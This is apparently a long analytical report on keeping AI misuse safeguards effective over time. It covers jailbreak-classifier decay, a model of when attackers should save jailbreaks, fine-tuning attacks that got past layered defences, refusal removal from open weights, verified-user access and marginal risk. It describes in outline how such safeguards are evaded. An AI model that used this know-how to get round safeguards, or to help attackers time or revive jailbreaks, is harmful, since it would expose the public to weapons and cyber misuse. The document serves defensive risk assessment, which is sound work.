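*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurement of decay. The researchers collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries from February to December 2023, to train a classifier on early attacks and test it on later ones. The benign queries came from real conversations with a chatbot. Most of the jailbreaks came from archived copies of a website where users voted on which ones worked. For each day, the researchers drew ten jailbreaks from the site. They drew half according to total votes, to imitate novices who pick something well known, and half according to how fast votes were rising, to imitate experienced users who follow trends. They then attached a different harmful request to each one.

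A classifier trained on the first month's data and then left unchanged went from missing 0.2% of jailbreaks to missing 5.5% over nine months. The increase came entirely from changes in what people typed.

The researchers then retrained the classifier every week without new human labels. The current version labelled the week's prompts, the researchers added those labels to the training data as if they were correct, and the retrained version handled the following week's prompts. Over the whole period, this cut the miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%, with the false positive rate held at 0.1%. Retraining with correct human labels did no better. The method worked because jailbreaks changed slowly, so each week's classifier still recognised most of the new ones and could learn from them.

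However, retraining needed enough human labels at the start to work well. *JailbreaksOverTime* reports a version of the experiment with only one week of human labels at the beginning and a looser false positive rate of 0.3%. In that version, the classifier missed 2.7% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining, 4.4% with monthly retraining and 4.5% with none, so monthly retraining barely helped. Retraining on only the half of the data that the classifier was least confident about, to save computing, led to slightly more misses than not retraining at all. A developer that reports retraining every week still has to show that the retraining works.

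Retraining also worked only because jailbreaks changed slowly. When the researchers tried two kinds of computer-generated attack that were absent from the data, the retrained classifier caught only 10% and 14% of the ones that produced harmful answers. A second system caught 51% and 79%. It starts from a harmful answer, separates the suspected jailbreak from the request, and tests whether the same jailbreak also gets the model to answer other forbidden requests. Because it tests what a prompt does, it can catch prompts that don't resemble earlier ones, and its performance stayed constant over the ten months. However, it missed more of the ordinary jailbreaks than the classifier did (about 4% of those that worked, at a 1% false positive rate), and it acts only after the model has produced something harmful. It is probably best used to find new attacks for the classifier to learn from.

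If the illustrative developer's leakage rose by about 0.6 percentage points a month, the average pace in this study, it would go from 2% at launch to the 5% limit in about five months. This is only an illustration, because the study measured a small classifier's misses, not leakage from a complete set of safeguards.

The pace is probably different today. Piet and colleagues studied single-turn attacks and assumed that the attackers didn't know about the detector or try to get round it. Attackers in 2026 use long conversations and automated search, and they know about classifiers, all of which should speed up the decay, but a large company can train its classifiers on far more than one month of data. The study's sample is also less varied than its size suggests, since about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks repeat 76 originals with different requests attached. The researchers counted each of those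 originals only from the day its votes peaked, which leaves out the period when few people had it and a developer was least likely to know about it.

Newer work has focused on detecting changes in attacks. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a monitor that watches for changes in a classifier's scores. It detected 17 of 20 shifts that the researchers had created with real jailbreaks. But a monitor like this can only detect attacks that visibly change the scores. One classifier scored a set of attacks so far towards "safe" that they looked the same as harmless text.

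*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests two detectors that compare a run of attack prompts with each known method and raise an alarm if no single method explains them. They caught 46% and 65% of unfamiliar sources. Adding either to an existing jailbreak filter intercepted a further 7 to 10 percentage points of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The technique assumes a stream of prompts already known to be attacks, so it would not find a new jailbreak hidden in ordinary traffic. Neither study repeats the nine-month measurement with recent attacks, so how quickly current safeguards weaken can only be guessed.

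Older areas of computer security have a longer, discouraging record. *DRIFT* (2026) found that detectors of malicious web domains missed many more of them as the years passed after training, and that annual retraining helped only briefly. *REPLICANT* (2026) tested ways of updating malware detectors that had been hardened against evasion. Updating them only on newly collected samples kept them current but made them easier to evade, with attacks succeeding about 20% of the time. When the updates also included fresh examples of evasion, the attacks' success rate stayed below 1%. If jailbreak classifiers behave similarly, a weekly update could improve a classifier's score on last week's traffic while making it easier for a determined attacker to evade.

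The false positive rate can also drift. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) explains that a threshold chosen on a tidy collection of harmless prompts may block a very different share of real ones. Suppose a developer sets its threshold to block 0.1% of harmless prompts and finds after launch that it blocks 1%. With a million harmless requests a day, that is 10,000 refusals instead of 1,000. If the developer loosens the threshold to stop the complaints, the classifier will miss more jailbreaks than it did in the launch test, even if attackers have learned nothing new.

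### Jailbreaks that attackers save for later

All these measurements rely on attacks that somebody has used or published. An attacker with a strong jailbreak may withhold it until a more capable model comes out. A July 2026 essay, *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, gives a simple model of that choice.

The attacker decides how many months, t, to wait. Waiting is risky because the developer may improve its classifiers, or someone else may find the same jailbreak and report it. The essay assumes that the chance of the jailbreak still working halves every h months. Waiting also has a benefit, since a more capable model is more useful to a criminal. If capability doubles every d months, the essay assumes that each doubling adds as much value as the jailbreak has today. With the value of using it now set at 1:

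value of waiting t months = 2^(−t/h) × (1 + t/d)

To find the best moment, compare two monthly rates. The value of a working jailbreak grows by a fraction 1/(d + t) per month, which shrinks as t increases. The chance that it still works falls by a constant fraction, ln 2/h. Waiting pays as long as the growth is faster than the fall, which gives a best wait of

t = h/ln 2 − d

or zero if that is negative. For d the essay uses 4.3 months, which is roughly how often the length of the tasks that AI models can complete has been doubling, according to the evaluation organisation METR. The table shows what follows for four half-lives.

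| Half-life of the jailbreak (h) | Best wait | Chance that it still works | Value compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Almost none | Almost 100% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 |

If the jailbreak's half-life is less than about 3 months, the attacker should use it at once. If the half-life is 12 months, the attacker should wait 13 months, even though the jailbreak will probably have stopped working by then, because the gain if it still works is about four times as large.

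The answer depends heavily on h, which nobody has measured well. The essay cites an estimate that undisclosed software flaws survive for a median of about five years. With h at 60 months, the formula gives a wait of almost seven years, which is much too far ahead to extrapolate AI capabilities sensibly. Jailbreaks probably stop working much sooner than software flaws do, since developers replace models and classifiers far more often. If releases come every three months and each new release blocks half of the saved jailbreaks, h is 3 months and saving them is pointless.

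*From safety research prompt to cross model universal* partly documents the history of one jailbreak, which a researcher found in September 2025 and later tried on 23 models from seven developers, using 179 requests about weapons and cyber attacks. It succeeded 84% to 100% of the time on the nine most vulnerable models. It never worked on newer Anthropic models, though it always worked on the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Grok models were among the easiest to break in late 2025 but later became much more resistant. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, still answered 26 of the 29 cyber requests.

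A single half-life for all models is therefore unrealistic. Someone who saved this jailbreak for Google's models would have had a fairly good chance of it still working, but saving it for Anthropic's models would have been a mistake. It might have lasted longer if the researcher had not been reporting it to developers since September 2025. But Pliny the Liberator independently came up with a similar one, so a jailbreak can lose its value even if its owner tells nobody.

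It is also hard to tell when a jailbreak has stopped working. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new classifier blocked one technique in over 99% of cases, so a single update can make a jailbreak nearly useless. Yet in VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*, the jailbreaker said that, to his knowledge, none of his jailbreaks had ever been fully patched, and that a few retries or changed words would revive them. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (December 2026) relayed another researcher's complaint that Claude still complied with prompts Anthropic had marked as resolved. Both claims come from jailbreakers themselves, and the latter is second-hand, but they are a reason to measure survival by re-running old attacks rather than by counting closed reports.

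The assumption about value is just as uncertain. If the value of a jailbreak doubles with each doubling of capability, instead of rising by a fixed amount, anyone whose jailbreak has a half-life longer than 4.3 months should wait forever. The model also leaves out real attackers' need for money, fear of arrest and worry about competitors. Impatience is easy to add to the original version. If an attacker values a gain a year from now half as much as the same gain today, the best wait for a jailbreak with a 12-month half-life falls from 13 months to 4.4, the same as for a patient attacker whose jailbreak has a 6-month half-life.

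The model also assumes that an attacker must choose between using a jailbreak now and using it later, but a careful attacker may be able to do both. In the data behind *Do Anything Now*, one family of jailbreaks took 109 days to get from Discord to prompt-sharing websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Its users had asked each other not to post it publicly, to avoid detection. They kept it secret so that they could go on using it, with no sign that they were waiting for a better AI model.

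The man who turned his tutorial into a product did the reverse and published first. The essay's argument fits well-funded groups better than either of these examples. Its author thinks it reasonably likely that some such groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but names none that has been caught doing so. I would treat the waiting times in the table as evidence that secrecy can be rational, not as a forecast of when attacks will happen.

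### Why a quiet month can mislead

When a developer confirms fewer new jailbreaks or receives fewer bounty reports, the safeguards may have become harder to break, or attackers may have moved to private channels or be saving their best methods. Neither count includes capable attackers who consider today's models too weak to bother with.

The danger is greatest when a stronger model comes out. Suppose nine attackers each hold a different jailbreak with a 12-month half-life and wait 13 months, the optimal time according to the formula. About four of the nine jailbreaks will still work. The attackers will start using them at about the same time, against a model that can do more damage, so leakage and pre-mitigation risk will rise together. The tests before that launch could easily miss all four, and a year with few attacks would have made the developer overconfident.

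None of the 198 jailbreaks that Gasmi and colleagues collected from public forums reached the top band of their risk scale. The researchers suggest that the most serious jailbreaks probably stay in private research or criminal forums. That is plausible, but the collection would look much the same if serious jailbreaks were simply rare.

Public claims can also make safeguards look worse than they are. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny claimed to have broken Fable 5 shortly after its release. Anthropic replied that some of the published answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already public. A July 2026 claim that a technique works on all leading models is harder to assess, because outsiders can't test the technique while its owner withholds it.

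The developer can estimate some of the jailbreaks it is missing by searching its stored conversations for earlier uses of each new jailbreak it confirms. Suppose it confirms two a month, and each had been in use for three months before anyone noticed. Then about six jailbreaks (2 × 3) were in use without the developer's knowledge at any given time. This assumes a steady rate, and six is a minimum because it leaves out jailbreaks that the developer never discovers or that their owners haven't yet used. The developer also has to keep conversations long enough, because if it deletes them after 30 days, every jailbreak will appear to be less than a month old.

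The developer therefore needs a fresh test, not just a lack of reports, to lower its estimate of leakage. It can also try to buy saved jailbreaks, though they may be expensive. By the essay's formula, someone holding a jailbreak with a 12-month half-life expects to make 1.9 times as much by waiting as by using it today, so a reward equal to the jailbreak's current value would be too low.

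## Keeping track of wider access: fine-tuning, new products, verified users and open weights

Leakage can rise when the developer offers the model in a new form or to new people, even if attackers learn nothing new. The illustrative developer measured the 2% on one product, the public chat app, with that app's safeguards and users. A second product built on the same model may lack one of those safeguards, and people who want to misuse the model can choose which product to use.

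To continue the illustration, suppose leakage is 2% because the classifier misses 10% of harmful attempts and the model's own refusals stop four-fifths of those. The developer then opens a second product in which the refusals no longer work, so leakage there is 10%. While the new product carries a tenth of the pre-mitigation risk, overall leakage is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10%, or 2.8%, well under the 5% ceiling. Once attackers notice and half the risk has moved to the new product, overall leakage is 6% and residual risk is 1.2 units against a tolerance of 1, even though neither product has changed. Applying the 5% ceiling to each product separately is therefore safer than applying it to the average.

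### Fine-tuning by customers

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Businesses use it to teach a model their house style or the vocabulary of their trade. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains and hosts the altered model.

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Refusal training comes afterwards and mostly teaches the model when to withhold that knowledge. Fine-tuning on a customer's examples then adjusts the same weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour), and if few of those examples involve refusals, the model can become less likely to refuse, even if the customer doesn't intend this. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a research survey,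 covers a class of attacks that use only benign data.

Fine-tuning doesn't change separate classifiers or lift account bans, but the classifiers may work less well on the altered model. OpenAI tunes its classifiers for each model, and a fine-tuned model is in effect a new one. Classifiers that read a model's internal activity, like those on GPT-5.6 Sol, are probably most at risk, since fine-tuning alters that activity. The developer can also check for misuse at two new points, by screening the training data before the job runs and by testing the altered model before the customer gets it.

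All of these layers can fail together. The survey describes how Halawi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's own service, using training data that hid its harmful content. The attack got past data screening, the safety examples added to training, tests of the finished model and classifiers on its answers. The survey also covers a study in which Murphy and colleagues combined fine-tuning with jailbreaks on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Nearly all the models reached near-perfect harmfulness scores, and only a very small share of the training data had to be harmful. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the first result is weak evidence about today's classifiers. But AISI warns that access to fine-tuning may introduce weaknesses that are hard to mitigate.

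*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that inspects a fine-tuning job and the resulting model for signs of an attack. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless jobs, the agent caught 56.2% of harmful ones with all its tools, 23.1% when it could only read the training data, and 1.4% when it could only question the finished model. A developer that relies on a short conversation with each new model will therefore miss almost all harmful jobs. More tools did not always help, and one combination of four caught only 4.2%. The agent also had trouble recognising harmless jobs as harmless. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, the full set of tools caught only 6.2% of attacks.

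Suppose customers submit 10,000 jobs a month, of which 10 are malicious (illustrative figures). At the 1% setting, the agent would flag about 6 of the malicious jobs and 100 of the harmless ones, so about 1 in 19 alarms would be a real attack. Human reviewers could manage that workload, but about 4 malicious models a month would still reach customers. The main remaining protection against these models would be the classifiers that check each answer, so the developer has to test the classifiers on fine-tuned models as well as on the original.

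Ending a fine-tuning service doesn't remove the models that customers have already made. OpenAI is restricting self-serve fine-tuning. According to the company's notice, which a customer quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing active customers can run new jobs until 6 January 2027, and their fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the underlying base model. A developer in that position has to keep testing fine-tuned models after it stops selling fine-tuning.

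### New products on the same model

Most AI companies offer their models both in a chat app and through a developer interface, which lets other businesses build the models into their own software. In 2024 Proof News found differences between the two, some quite big, because companies had put extra safeguards on their own chatbots. A researcher told the outlet that the two were essentially different products.

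The figures that a company publishes may cover only one form of access. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of 250,000 conversations from one week involved requests that broke the company's election rules. The usage figures describe Claude.ai, the consumer app, so they are a poor guide to what happens when a campaign or a spammer builds a tool on the developer interface.

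Developer interfaces do have some safeguards. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* explains that classifiers on the interface check both requests and answers, but deliberately only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offers customers free additional filters for other kinds of harm, but they have to contact the company to find out how to enable them. A leakage figure measured in the app might therefore apply fairly well to the interface for biological weapons, but might not apply at all for fraud.

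Offering a model through a cloud platform involves another company. When customers use Claude through Google's cloud, a classifier looks for suspected child sexual abuse material. According to Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, it filters only the images in requests and does not check the model's outputs. That may be sensible for a model that mainly writes text, but a list of safeguards that recorded only "classifier: on" would omit this limitation. The developer should therefore record what each classifier checks on each platform.

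Agent products, in which the model acts as well as writes, can need new safeguards. When Anthropic tested a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it found that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. Before launch, the company built new ways to detect misuse and added the option to disable the tool for suspicious accounts. A classifier trained on conversations may not flag a harmful series of clicks if each click is harmless by itself. Pre-mitigation risk also rises, because the user no longer has to carry out the steps.

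A developer can find the most obvious gaps with little effort by keeping a table with a row for each product and a column for each safeguard, and testing every combination daily with a few requests that the safeguard should block. With 6 products and 4 safeguards, that is 24 checks a day. These checks will reveal a missing safeguard, but the developer has to attack each product properly to find out whether a safeguard is weak.

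### Verified users

Some people make dangerous requests as part of their job. Anthropic classes penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and the development of working exploits as high-risk dual use. It says legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A classifier can rarely establish either from the text of a conversation. Anthropic therefore expected Fable 5 to block these requests until the company had better controls to limit access to known good actors.

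Verification programmes supply that missing information. Anthropic has introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology work. It has a similar programme for security staff. In *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email that a customer posted online, Anthropic tells the applicant that it will no longer block basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work by default. The approval covers a single organisation's accounts, so a company with several organisations has to apply for each. The email also includes a note on ongoing monitoring.

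OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers an applicant's governance and safety first, including its biosafety and security controls.

These programmes loosen the classifiers but keep monitoring and bans, which should work better than usual because the developer knows who the customer is. They may also help protect the public product, because the developer is under less pressure to loosen its classifiers if biologists can use a separate programme. But within the programme, safety depends mostly on whether the vetting was right and whether the person using the account is the one who passed it.

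A thief who takes over a verified account gets the looser safeguards without needing a jailbreak. In 2025 Anthropic described how it vetted users whom it exempted from its weapons classifiers. Staff manually checked whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with company policies, and how well it protected its information, which is partly a defence against theft. Anthropic also paid outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for leaked credentials. That will catch accounts offered for sale, but it is less likely to catch accounts that a thief keeps or that an authorised employee misuses.

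The size of the list matters as well. In the illustrative example, the public app leaves residual risk of 0.4 units a year, so 0.6 units remain before the developer reaches its tolerance. Suppose each stolen or misused verified account adds 0.05 units, and this happens to 1% of accounts a year. The largest list the developer can afford is then:

0.6 ÷ (0.01 × 0.05) = 1,200 accounts

If the rate is 3%, the limit falls to 400. The rate may well rise as the list grows, because the first applicants tend to be well-known laboratories and later ones are harder to check. The developer will also have little data on theft at the start, so it should set the limit cautiously and raise it only as evidence comes in. It can allow a longer list by making each account less valuable to a thief. For example, it can lift only the safeguards each customer needs lifted, which for a vaccine laboratory wouldn't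 include those against hacking, and it can have approvals expire after a year unless the customer renews them.

### Open weights

When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The developer has no accounts to ban, and users can leave out the classifiers. It also can't patch a jailbreak in copies it doesn't host. It can publish a corrected version, but people who prefer the old one will keep and share their copies. The only remaining safeguards are those trained into the weights, and AISI reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove trained refusals.

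AISI's experts needed much less time to jailbreak open-weight models than well-defended closed ones. They needed about as little for closed models from companies with weaker defences, and for less protected types of request. The written summary of Davies's talk gives the difference as 15 times. Davies doesn't give that number in the talk, where he says only that there has been much less progress when attackers can manipulate the weights. If the figure refers to time, a jailbreak that takes 5 hours on a closed model would take about 20 minutes on an open one. That comparison probably understates the problem, because someone who has trained the refusals away no longer needs a jailbreak.

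The illustrative developer should therefore assume that leakage after an open release will be close to 100%. Residual risk would then be nearly the full 20 units, or 20 times the tolerance. An open release can meet the tolerance only if the model itself is less dangerous, so the developer would have to reduce pre-mitigation risk and make that reduction hard to reverse, a property researchers call tamper resistance.

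The leading method is to filter dangerous material out of the training data before pretraining, so that the model never learns it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), strict filtering is the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, and undoing it takes orders of magnitude more computation than undoing safeguards added later. The main evidence comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who found that filtering selectively reduced a language model's performance on dual-use questions and that reversing this took up to 10,000 fine-tuning steps, or 305 million tokens (fragments of text).

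That is a lot compared with other defences, but little compared with an attacker's budget. A standard rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (model weight) per token. For a model with 7 billion parameters, 305 million tokens would need about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, which one data-centre chip could do in less than a day. Finding suitable text and knowing how to use it may be bigger obstacles than the computing cost.

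Two newer results suggest that filtering can achieve more. The protein study applied it to models that predict protein sequences much as a chatbot predicts text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins, and larger models tended to lose more. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering and suppressed a subject during pretraining, by interrupting ordinary training with steps that made the model worse at it. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as many tokens of fine-tuning to match an unfiltered model at predicting medical text as a model that had only been through filtering. It is unknown whether this would hold for a model large enough to be dangerous, although the trade-off between resistance and general performance improved with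 size.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes how much of this resistance is real. Different sets of internal numbers can represent the same behaviour, and the choice of representation affects how fast fine-tuning changes a model. By changing the representation in an unfiltered model, the researchers reproduced, with few resources, the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues had measured in a filtered one. The unfiltered model had been trained on the harmful material, so slow change under fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. The researchers conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once the representation is taken into account. This doesn't settle whether filtering makes a model less dangerous when people use it as released, but it is a serious objection to relying on filtering against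 anyone willing to retrain the model.

The length of a fine-tuning test can also affect its result. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defences against malicious fine-tuning erode when an attacker continues training, and whether conclusions from short tests still hold. A developer that stops its test attack after a few hundred steps may report resistance that would soon have disappeared with more training. Developers should state the training budget they tested and measure pre-mitigation risk after a determined attempt at retraining, using several training methods.

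Staged release offers some protection against mistakes. The developer could host the model for several months, study how people misuse it, and publish the weights only if the results are good. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats both staged release and monitoring after release as open problems. Waiting also reduces the developer's influence, since open models trail closed ones by only months and a competitor may publish something similar first. Even after a long wait, the developer can't take back published weights, so its risk estimate has to allow for retraining methods that nobody has invented yet.

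### Access changes that void the last measurement

The illustrative developer should stop relying on its last leakage figure when any of the following happens:

- Customers gain the ability to fine-tune the model, or the developer changes how it screens their training data.
- The model becomes available in a new app, on a developer interface or through a cloud platform.
- An existing product gains a tool that lets the model act, such as running code or operating a computer.
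- A safeguard becomes optional, or another company takes over running it.
- The developer opens the product to a much larger or different group of users, for example by adding a free version.
- A verified-user programme starts, or begins to allow a new type of task or applicant.
- The list of verified accounts outgrows the number assumed in the risk estimate, or someone steals one of the accounts.
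- The developer releases the weights, or someone steals or leaks them. In this case, the developer needs a new estimate of pre-mitigation risk, because a new test of the hosted safeguards would reveal nothing about the copies.

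## Adjusting the target when capabilities grow or the outside world catches up

A control target can become inadequate even if the safeguards, products and users stay the same. It is adequate only for the pre-mitigation risk the developer assumed when setting it, and that risk rises if the model becomes more useful to people who want to cause harm.

The table continues the illustrative example, in which the developer tolerates 1 unit of expected harm a year.

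| Illustrative case | Pre-mitigation risk | Leakage | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 20 | 2% | 0.4 |
| Leakage doubles | 20 | 4% | 0.8 |
| Pre-mitigation risk doubles | 40 | 2% | 0.8 |
| Both double | 40 | 4% | 1.6 |

Either change alone leaves the model within its tolerance of 1 unit, but the two together exceed it, even though 4% is below the 5% target. The 5% target was based on a pre-mitigation risk of 20 units. At 40 units, the target has to drop to 1 ÷ 40, or 2.5%, so 4% is too high.

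Tightening the target is easier than showing that the safeguards meet it. The illustrative launch test allowed up to 8 successes in 300 attempts. To support a 2.5% ceiling with the same confidence, the developer could allow only 2 in 300, and safeguards with a true failure rate of 2% would pass about 6% of the time. A test that such safeguards would usually pass needs roughly 6,500 attempts, because 2% and 2.5% are hard to tell apart. Improving the safeguards may well take less work than running that many attempts. If their failure rate fell to 1%, about 600 attempts would be enough.

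### How a released model becomes more capable

*CENTRY* (2026), a framework for estimating AI risk over time, treats a model's risk as something that can change with the data, computing resources, algorithm or deployment conditions, all of which can change after launch.

The most obvious way for a deployed model's capabilities to grow is an update that keeps the model's old name. Customers get a different model, but the capability score on file is from the previous one. The pace of new releases gives a rough idea of how much a large update could add. In 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months, or faster.

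Suppose pre-mitigation risk also doubled every eight months, though harm need not grow in line with task length. With leakage steady at 2%, the illustrative model would reach its tolerance after almost 11 months. It would get there in five months if only leakage rose, at the 0.6 percentage points a month assumed earlier, and in about three if both rose. A re-testing schedule based on either trend alone would be too slow.

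A model can become more capable without any change to its weights if it gets a better scaffold, which is software that lets it use other programs or split a job into parts. On SWE-bench, a set of software engineering tasks, AISI compared models with minimal scaffolds to the best agents built by outside developers. The difference was largest in late 2024, when scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, a new model with a minimal scaffold did not match the best agent from the previous generation, so a good scaffold improved performance at least as much as a new model did. The gap has since shown signs of closing, though AISI can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less, the tasks have become too easy, or scaffold builders haven't caught up with the latest models.

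A 40% gain on ordinary software tasks could raise risk by much less than 40%, if the model was already good enough at the steps that matter or if something else holds attackers back. It could also raise risk by more, because gains compound over a long attack. If an attack has ten steps that must all succeed, and the model manages each one 80% of the time, the whole attack works about 11% of the time. Raising the success rate for each step to 86% doubles that to 22%.

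Users can also apply more computing power to each task. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt and recorded their progress at each level of token use. A 100-million-token attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Many attackers could afford that, so a capability test with a much smaller budget could understate what attackers can do with the model.

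Extra computing power doesn't help indefinitely. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. The difference matters to a developer because a better scaffold might well fix the second problem but is less likely to fix the first.

Finally, users learn to get better work out of a model, which researchers call elicitation. AISI thinks its tests slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because it didn't tune its set-up to them. A developer's launch test can have the same weakness, so some of what looks like growth after launch is ability the model always had. There is much less public data on elicitation, or on updates released under the same model name, than on scaffolds.

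According to Ziosi and colleagues, the safety margin in the European Union's code must also allow for tests that understate a model's ability and for capability gains after the assessment, but developers often leave such margins out. If the illustrative developer had allowed for a 40% rise in pre-mitigation risk before its next test, it would have planned for 28 units and set its target at about 3.6% instead of 5%. It should also repeat the capability test on a schedule, with the safeguards off, using the best publicly available scaffold and as much computing power as its assumed attacker could buy.

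### When other models can do the same thing

Pre-mitigation risk is the risk a model adds, so it depends on the baseline, meaning what people could already do without the model. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. In its hypothetical example, someone jailbreaks a model to make it find the flaw. Anthropic rates the jailbreak as severe in December 2021, assuming that no other tool could find the flaw then. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output gives an attacker nothing new, and the jailbreak's rating on Anthropic's draft severity scale drops to zero.

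By the same reasoning, Anthropic aims to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. If many models can find a flaw, Anthropic would rather let Fable 5 find it too, so that defenders can fix it. What Fable 5 blocks therefore changes as competitors' models improve. But Anthropic aims to block it from writing ransomware or building working exploits regardless of what other models can do.

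How fast the baseline moves depends largely on how far open-weight models trail closed ones, since safeguards are easiest to remove from open-weight models. In October 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the underlying scores in *The Epoch Brief*, but caution that some rest on only a few tests. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162).

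Other estimates vary with the subject and the test. In mid-2026 AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in cyber capability, down from six to ten through most of 2025. For general capability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated a general lag of 93 days on 3 December. A developer that used a general-capability estimate for cyber risk could therefore expect the baseline to catch up months before it does.

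Attackers can now get advanced cyber capabilities from GLM-5.3 without jailbreaking a closed model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build complete exploits on its own, about five months after Anthropic announced the first model able to do so. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues were writing for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch's researchers also found the model highly capable. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. It produced working attacks on six recent releases, using about $1,000 of computing for each.

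A leak that helps someone do only this now adds little. A leak of the best closed models' full ability still adds a lot, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 171 on Epoch's cyber index. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, similarly concluded that the earlier GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The baseline may catch up with a model left unchanged for seven months, but a developer that keeps updating its model stays ahead and has to keep its safeguards strong.

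A model still adds risk even when an open-weight model of equal ability is available. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists three conditions that would have to hold for the added risk to be zero: attackers must know about the other model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. The paper describes the first two as questionable and the third as unlikely, because models with different strengths can be more useful together. A well-known chatbot may also attract people who would never set up a model on their own computers.

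In the illustrative example, suppose an open-weight model catches up completely, but the people behind 30% of the potential harm wouldn't switch to it. The added risk then falls from 20 units to 6, and the control target loosens from 5% to about 17%. If the developer assumed everyone would switch, it would conclude that it needed no safeguards.

### The dispute over marginal risk

Marginal risk is the difference a model makes compared with some baseline. In the last example, marginal risk fell by 70%, but the world became more dangerous. If the people behind the other 70% of the potential harm use the open-weight model with its safeguards removed, they cause 14 units of expected harm a year. The developer's safeguards had previously held the total to 0.4.

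Supporters of marginal risk can accept this and still say that others are responsible for the 14 units. Strict safeguards on the hosted model wouldn't prevent that harm and would hinder biologists and security staff. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also favors measuring the increase in risk where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks, but as an absolute amount, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

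The disagreement is mostly about whether the baseline should include competitors' models. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to this comparison in their safety policies, explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI attached the most detailed conditions. It would lower its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that another developer had released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, and only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic said it might lower its own requirements in a similar case, and would then press the US government to regulate. According to Stelling and colleagues, Google DeepMind's policy allowed comparisons with competitors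 to justify deployment but gave no method for weighing them.

These conditions are hard to check. Developers struggle to measure their own models' capabilities, let alone a competitor's, and competitors keep some safeguards secret. A company that wants to relax its own safeguards also has a reason to overestimate its rivals' capabilities and underestimate their safeguards. Open-weight models are the easiest to check because anyone can download and test them.

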